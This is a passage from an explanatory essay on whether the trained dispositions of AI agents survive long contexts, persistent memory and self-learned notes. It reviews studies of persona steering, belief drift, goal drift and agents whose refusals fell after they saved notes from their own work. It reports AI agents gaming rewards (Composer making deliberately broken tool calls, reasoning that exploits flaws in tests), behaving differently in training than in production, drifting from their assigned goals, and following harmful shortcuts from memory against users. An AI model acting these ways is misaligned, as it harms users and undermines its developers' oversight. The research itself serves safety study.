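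### What the feedback misses

When an agent saves a mistaken note, such as the billing agent's remark that a failing test is unreliable, no training feedback corrects it. If the vendor later trains on the session, the note's tokens may receive gradient, but the reward depends on how the user responded that day, and the harm may only appear months later. One company's session is also a tiny part of a batch of billions of tokens. Luo and colleagues trained on notes only within a single task and for a single user, and they leave memory that lasts across tasks or serves several people to future work.

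Training also does not cover the tools that a customer adds later. Cursor trained Composer in an environment that copied its product, with roughly ten tools, according to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025). If a company connects its own invoicing program, the model was never rewarded for using that tool in training, and it can rely only on the tool's description and its general skill at using such descriptions.

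The length of training tasks sets another limit. In *ECHO* (2026), a training attempt could use at most 192,000 tokens, spread over several contexts of 32,000. Li and colleagues allowed about 320,000 tokens, and Luo and colleagues limited a code repair to 40 actions. Commercial developers probably train on longer attempts, but deployed agents also run for much longer, as in the 30-hour proof mentioned earlier.

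Longer attempts are also harder to learn from, because one reward covers more decisions. Suppose a good early note raises the chance of eventual success from 50 to 52 per cent. Telling those two rates apart reliably takes roughly 10,000 attempts with the note and 10,000 without it. Luo and colleagues' whole training run had 12,800 attempts. Gradient descent can change a weight without a statistically significant result, but a signal this weak is easily lost among other signals. Cursor faces a similar problem. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, and Jackson and colleagues expect responses to become rarer, though clearer, as agents take on longer tasks.

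### Do trained habits carry over?

The argument that skills learned in training carry over to new tasks rests on how varied the training is. Luo and colleagues used 11,218 repair tasks from 93 code repositories and 26,597 research questions. A model can't succeed on these by remembering one project's details, so the reward mostly favours procedures that work on any project. Garg's transformers similarly had to learn a method because each training example used a new function. The results fit this argument, since the skill that Jin's model learned on two sets of questions helped on five others. Luo's 9-billion-weight model rose from 14.8 to 27.6 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which was not part of its training.

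A model's existing habits can also help it use a new tool that resembles a familiar one. Luo and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to various memory actions before training. When the actions were written as ordinary file commands, the average probability per token ranged from about 30 to 93 per cent, depending on the action. Giving the file tool a name new to the model hardly changed these figures.

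In other results from the same papers, habits did not carry over. The model gave the six dedicated memory tools a lower probability than file commands, and during training it tried them in only 53 of 261,941 responses. In the compaction table, training without compaction improved GLM-4.7-Flash in a single context, but with compaction switched on it did worse than the untrained model. The larger GLM-4.5-Air did not have this problem. A 3-billion-weight version of Jin's model scored 8.8 per cent on one of the five unfamiliar sets of questions, while a similar model trained to reason without search scored 22.4 per cent.

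A habit may also depend on the training environment. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can sometimes tell whether its environment is fake or real, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. Cursor tries to make its training and production environments as alike as possible, which is sensible, but it can't reproduce every customer's computer.

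The evidence supports the view that models carry over procedures learned in training, such as when to search, what to save and how to resume after a summary, as long as the new setting resembles the old one. There is much less evidence about whether they carry over the ability to judge content. If every document in training was accurate, the model was never rewarded for doubting one, and it will follow a false document as readily as a true one. Training that includes misleading documents could change this, but only for the kinds of deception the developers included.

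### Does rewarded reasoning recreate Pope's two levels?

Training on long chains of reasoning looks rather similar to the human arrangement that Pope argued AI lacked, in which evolution built a learning process in the brain and then left it almost entirely alone. Gradient descent takes the place of evolution, and the inner learning process is the model trying ideas, noticing errors and changing course within a single attempt. The usual reward for a mathematics problem or a program is also not based on human values.

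The resemblance is weaker on Pope's other two conditions. He estimated that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, for each update by evolution. A single attempt in Li's experiments had at most 320,000 steps of inner learning, even if each token is generously counted as one step. Each update of the weights used a batch of 128 attempts, with up to 41 million tokens in total, but the attempts could not learn from one another. Cursor collects billions of tokens for each new version of Composer, which reaches Pope's figure, but these also come from separate sessions.

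The larger difference is in supervision. Gradient descent acts on the reasoning itself, token by token, while evolution cannot write what an animal learned into its genes. Each attempt also starts from weights that already hold a great deal of information about what people value, far more than a newborn inherits.

However, rewarding outcomes only loosely constrains how a model reasons. A reward for passing tests reinforces whatever reasoning came before the pass, including a plan to exploit a flaw in the tests. Developers could reward the reasoning directly, but the model might then learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable while it solves the problem some other way. They could also let models reason in their activations instead of in text, but people could then check little of that reasoning.

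The outer training process was running the whole time Composer was deliberately making broken tool calls, and it still rewarded the wrong thing, so Mowshowitz was right that supervision can exist and fail. But Cursor's developers noticed the problem and corrected it, which evolution could not do when humans invented contraception. Rewarded reasoning therefore seems to bring AI somewhat closer to Pope's conditions without meeting them. An agent that keeps revising its own notes for months after release comes closer, because its learning continues from one session to the next with no weight update afterward.

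### Weights that change during use

All of this assumes that the weights stay fixed between releases, an assumption some researchers want to remove. Behrouz and colleagues describe an ordinary transformer as having two extreme speeds, because what its attention layers hold changes with every token, while the weights that store its long-term knowledge never change during use. Their experimental model, HOPE, has parts that update at a range of speeds in between. The faster parts soon lose what they store, and the slower ones retain it for longer. The model also learns part of the rule by which it modifies itself.

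Gains in such a system would be hard to classify. They would build up across sessions as saved notes do, but they would be stored in the weights, where nobody can delete a mistake as they could delete a line in a file. Updates made by gradient descent on prediction errors count as training feedback by the definition used here, even though no person or test has judged whether the new content is true or harmful. Cursor's cycle also changes the weights every few hours, but it tests each version before release. A model that updated itself during a customer's session would skip that step unless its developer built in an equivalent check.

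## Do trained dispositions hold as context and memory grow?

A deployed agent can study a company's files, write its own programs and build up notes for months, and most of what it acquires gets no training feedback. The dispositions it had at release therefore have to keep it honest and stop it from, for example, sending customer records to a stranger. Soares's worry applies to such an agent if those dispositions weaken as it gains more information and tools.

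Trained dispositions could weaken because someone fills the context with material chosen to change the model's behavior, such as one-sided arguments or bad examples. They could also weaken as a side effect of ordinary work, such as reading reports and saving notes. Drift from ordinary use would be harder to prevent, because a company can screen for hostile material but can't stop an agent from doing its job.

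### How many examples outweigh a trained habit?

An earlier section weighed tasks by multiplying a prior by the evidence in the context. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Eric Bigelow and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to behaviour. Suppose training has made a model unlikely to answer questions as someone who thinks life is meaningless would, and the context contains N examples of such answers. The odds that the model's next answer follows the examples are given by

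ln(odds) = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the logarithm of the odds before any examples, so it is negative for a behaviour that training has suppressed. The constant γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less than the last. With the invented values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Examples in context | ln(odds) | Chance of following the examples |
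|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 25 | 1 | 73% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

The behaviour changes slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. It becomes more likely than not when N passes

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

which is 4², or 16, in this case. Stronger training moves this point but doesn't remove it. If training had made the behaviour start at odds of about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 55, b would be −8 and the crossover would come at 64 examples.

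Real contexts are rarely so one-sided. In the formula's derivation, each example of the opposite behaviour cancels one example of the suppressed behaviour. If 60 per cent of the examples favoured the suppressed behaviour and 40 per cent opposed it, the evidence would be a fifth as strong and the crossover would come at 400 examples. Evenly mixed examples would have no effect. The experiments used only consistent examples, so they did not test this part of the theory.

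Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to five personas, three of them harmful, using up to 128 examples. They also changed the prior directly through *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations. In the formula, this adds a constant to b. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. A Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size gave nearly the same result. Long runs of examples can also weaken a model's refusals.

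The formula fits the data closely, but the researchers had to estimate its constants separately for each model and persona, so a developer can't use it to predict how much context a new behaviour will take. Larger models weren't more resistant. A Llama model with 70 billion weights followed the personas after only a few examples, while the smaller models often needed more. All these models date from 2024. Steering could in principle offset the evidence in a context, but very strong steering made the models' answers close to random.

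### Views after an argument and after a long read

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a long stretch of context. In some experiments, another model argued with the model for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or about requests that one of them would accept and the other refuse. In others, nobody tried to persuade the model. It read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched them on the web, and then answered political survey questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed.

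| Model | Debate | Persuasion with relevant facts | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

Deliberate argument changed more answers than reading did, but the questions also differed, so persuasion may not explain the whole gap. Models may also change a few answers by chance when asked the same question twice.

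Some of the changes are hardly faults. GPT-5 changed its mind most often when the other model supplied relevant facts, which is reasonable. Other changes were toward caution. Claude often refused the contested requests, which made it more likely to convince its partner that a request was harmful. A high percentage in the table therefore shows that a model's view was easy to change, but not that the model became less safe.

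A model's actions can change without a matching change in its stated views. Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. After web research, GPT-5 changed its stated view on 1.7 per cent of questions and its choice of action on 9.9 per cent. In the persuasion experiments, stated views changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

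When the models read conservative texts, their views generally moved further as the reading grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while any change from progressive texts usually came early. The models' answers already leaned progressive, so they had more room to move in a conservative direction.

Removing the relevant passages did not reliably prevent the change. Grok 4 changed 90 per cent of its answers after reading a smaller set of conservative texts, and still did so when the researchers hid the 200 sentences most closely related to each topic. Geng and colleagues concluded that a text's general framing has more influence than its specific information. But 50 of the related sentences alone also changed 90 per cent of Grok's answers, so either the framing or the information seems to have been enough.

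### Keeping an assigned goal

An agent usually gets its goal from its instructions and its habit of sticking to that goal from training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this habit by putting four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions told an agent to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and no purchase could serve both goals. The agent then received emails and news articles that pushed it towards the other goal but contained no instruction to switch.

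The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that the agent spent on the right stocks when put under this pressure, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every model.

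In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly after 64 simulated quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. After the switch, the agents were generally better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones they already held.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the messages sent to the agent but replaced its own replies with meaningless text, and drift grew as these replies accumulated. The agents therefore seem to have drifted more by copying the pattern of earlier replies, as Bigelow's formula would suggest, than by losing track of a distant instruction, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically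 significant.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under pressure alone, none of them drifted noticeably over 30 quarters, partly because the instructions stated the goal very firmly. Firm instructions had also nearly eliminated this kind of drift in the 2024 tests, although GPT-4o mini drifted again in the repeated experiment.

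The newer models did worse when they took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. With extended reasoning on, Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered fully. When the takeover followed a 32-quarter temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. The others typically put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones.

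A company does something similar when it upgrades its billing agent to a better model but keeps the old agent's notes and session history. That history can mislead the new model even if nobody chose it with bad intentions. But the effect varied with the task. In a simulated emergency room, most of the newer models recovered completely after a takeover. The takeover in the first investment test used a single GPT-4o mini run, so another history might have given different results.

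When the instructions changed halfway through a session, Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, while Claude with reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models switched. A model's obedience to its main instructions in a simple conflict poorly predicted these failures. Qwen3 was among the most obedient when a user message contradicted its main instructions, but it readily adopted another agent's drift.

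Goal drift is harder to interpret as evidence about trained values, because the goal came from the prompt. In the emergency room test, agents were instructed to treat insured patients before uninsured ones, and the pressure to drift came from patients dying. An agent with a perfect score left sicker people waiting. In the investment tests, pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, values that developers train into models. Some drift may therefore come from trained dispositions overriding an instruction. Menon and colleagues also note that agents that cannot be moved from a goal could be harder to correct.

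### Narrow examples, broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Examples in the context can have a similar effect without changing the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether a narrow bad behaviour in the context spreads to harmless questions on other subjects. It finds that harmful examples alone are not enough, and that the effect also depends on whether the context frames them as something to continue.

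The paper describes an earlier explanation, in which a model's safety training competes with its tendency to follow the context. That tendency also lets the billing agent adopt a rounding rule it has never seen, so training it away would make the agent less capable. Researchers chose the bad examples in these tests, and an ordinary session would seldom contain a long run of them. The misbehaviour should also end when the examples leave the context, unless something the agent saved from the session brings it back.

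### When an agent's own experience makes it less safe

Saving lessons from ordinary work can also weaken an agent's refusals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent based on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of software repairs for three rounds and write down useful strategies. They then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4 per cent of the requests without the notes and 54.4 per cent with them in its context. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

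Bigelow's formula suggests a possible reason. The notes came from a long series of requests, all of which the agent had carried out, so together they may have acted as evidence that it should do whatever it was asked. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too much on past experience. When they told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals recovered to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original level.

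*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found the same problem in a simulated household, where the agents' memories came only from harmless tasks. Harmful requests succeeded much more often after the first stage of learning. The rate stayed high, and no model returned to its original level of safety. The paper calls the loss "compounding". The rapid fall and levelling off look more like a one-time loss, but safety kept declining in longer runs of more than 800 steps.

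A single incident can change an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B, testing it on ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds earn good ratings. Bigelow's formula doesn't describe this change, because the agent drew a general rule from one case and applied it everywhere.

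The researchers also wrote by hand 40 sets of memories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that followed such shortcuts against the user's interests in more than 60 per cent of cases. In one case, Gemini advised a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. None of the models behaved this way without the memories. Because the researchers designed these memories to mislead, the figure measures how vulnerable the models are, not how often they would fail this way in normal use. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe answers among the seven models, so a developer's training seems to make some difference.

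A scaffold can weaken refusals even if the model's disposition stays the same. Shao and colleagues searched automatically for the arrangement of model calls that scored best on programming exercises. The winning arrangement made three attempts at each task and had the model combine them into one answer. It refused 5.6 per cent of requests for harmful programs, compared with 36.3 per cent for a single attempt. If the attempts were independent and the system refused only when all three attempts did, the expected rate would be 0.363³, or about 4.8 per cent. Most of the fall could therefore come from the arrangement itself. Instructing the model to consider safety when combining the attempts raised the refusal rate only to 13.1 per cent.

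Agents also accepted dangerous tools without checking them for problems. Shao and colleagues asked six models to turn public software projects into tools the models could use, and hid malicious code in some of the projects. No model refused more than 7.3 per cent of the malicious projects. When told to check for safety first, the two models for which the researchers report results refused about 69 per cent, so the models could evidently recognise much of the danger when prompted to look for it.

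### Does alignment carry over?

Pope argued in 2023 that alignment mostly survives gains in capability. He listed eight alignment techniques, including training on human ratings, and eleven recent capability advances, including a model design with built-in retrieval. He expected none of the advances to ruin any of the techniques. Adding retrieval might upset settings tuned for an ordinary model and would give developers another component to monitor, but he thought ordinary engineering could deal with both problems. He also noted that the researchers behind these advances had not been trying to preserve compatibility, so a little effort should reduce the interference further.

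Pope's claim is about techniques, which developers can adjust and reapply to a changed system. It doesn't follow that dispositions survive when a company adds months of notes to a model without further training. Human ratings might work well for training agents with large memories if developers trained them with those memories present, but dispositions trained without them might weaken. Pope urged researchers to pair techniques with advances and measure the interference. The experiments on learning from experience come close to that, and they found a good deal of interference.

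Pope was less confident about AI systems that refine their own training data. He thought models get their values mostly from data, so a system that repeatedly learned from its own output could drift unpredictably away from human values. He still considered the risk manageable, because training a behaviour in one situation mainly produces similar behaviour in similar situations. Saved notes also feed a model's output back into its later behaviour, though without training. By his reasoning, notes about repairing code should mostly affect coding, including how the model handles requests for harmful code.

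There is also evidence that dispositions can hold. GPT-5.1, a 2025 model and the newest in the goal experiments, kept or recovered its goal in nearly every investment test. Reading changed only 13.5 per cent of GPT-5's political answers, and clearer instructions reduced drift in several experiments. These results suggest that better training and careful prompts can help, at least over a single long session. The experiments didn't test agents that work from their own notes for months. The published training methods in the previous section mostly reward memory within one task. A model trained that way has had little practice at refusing a request when its notes list hundreds of requests it carried out and none it refused.
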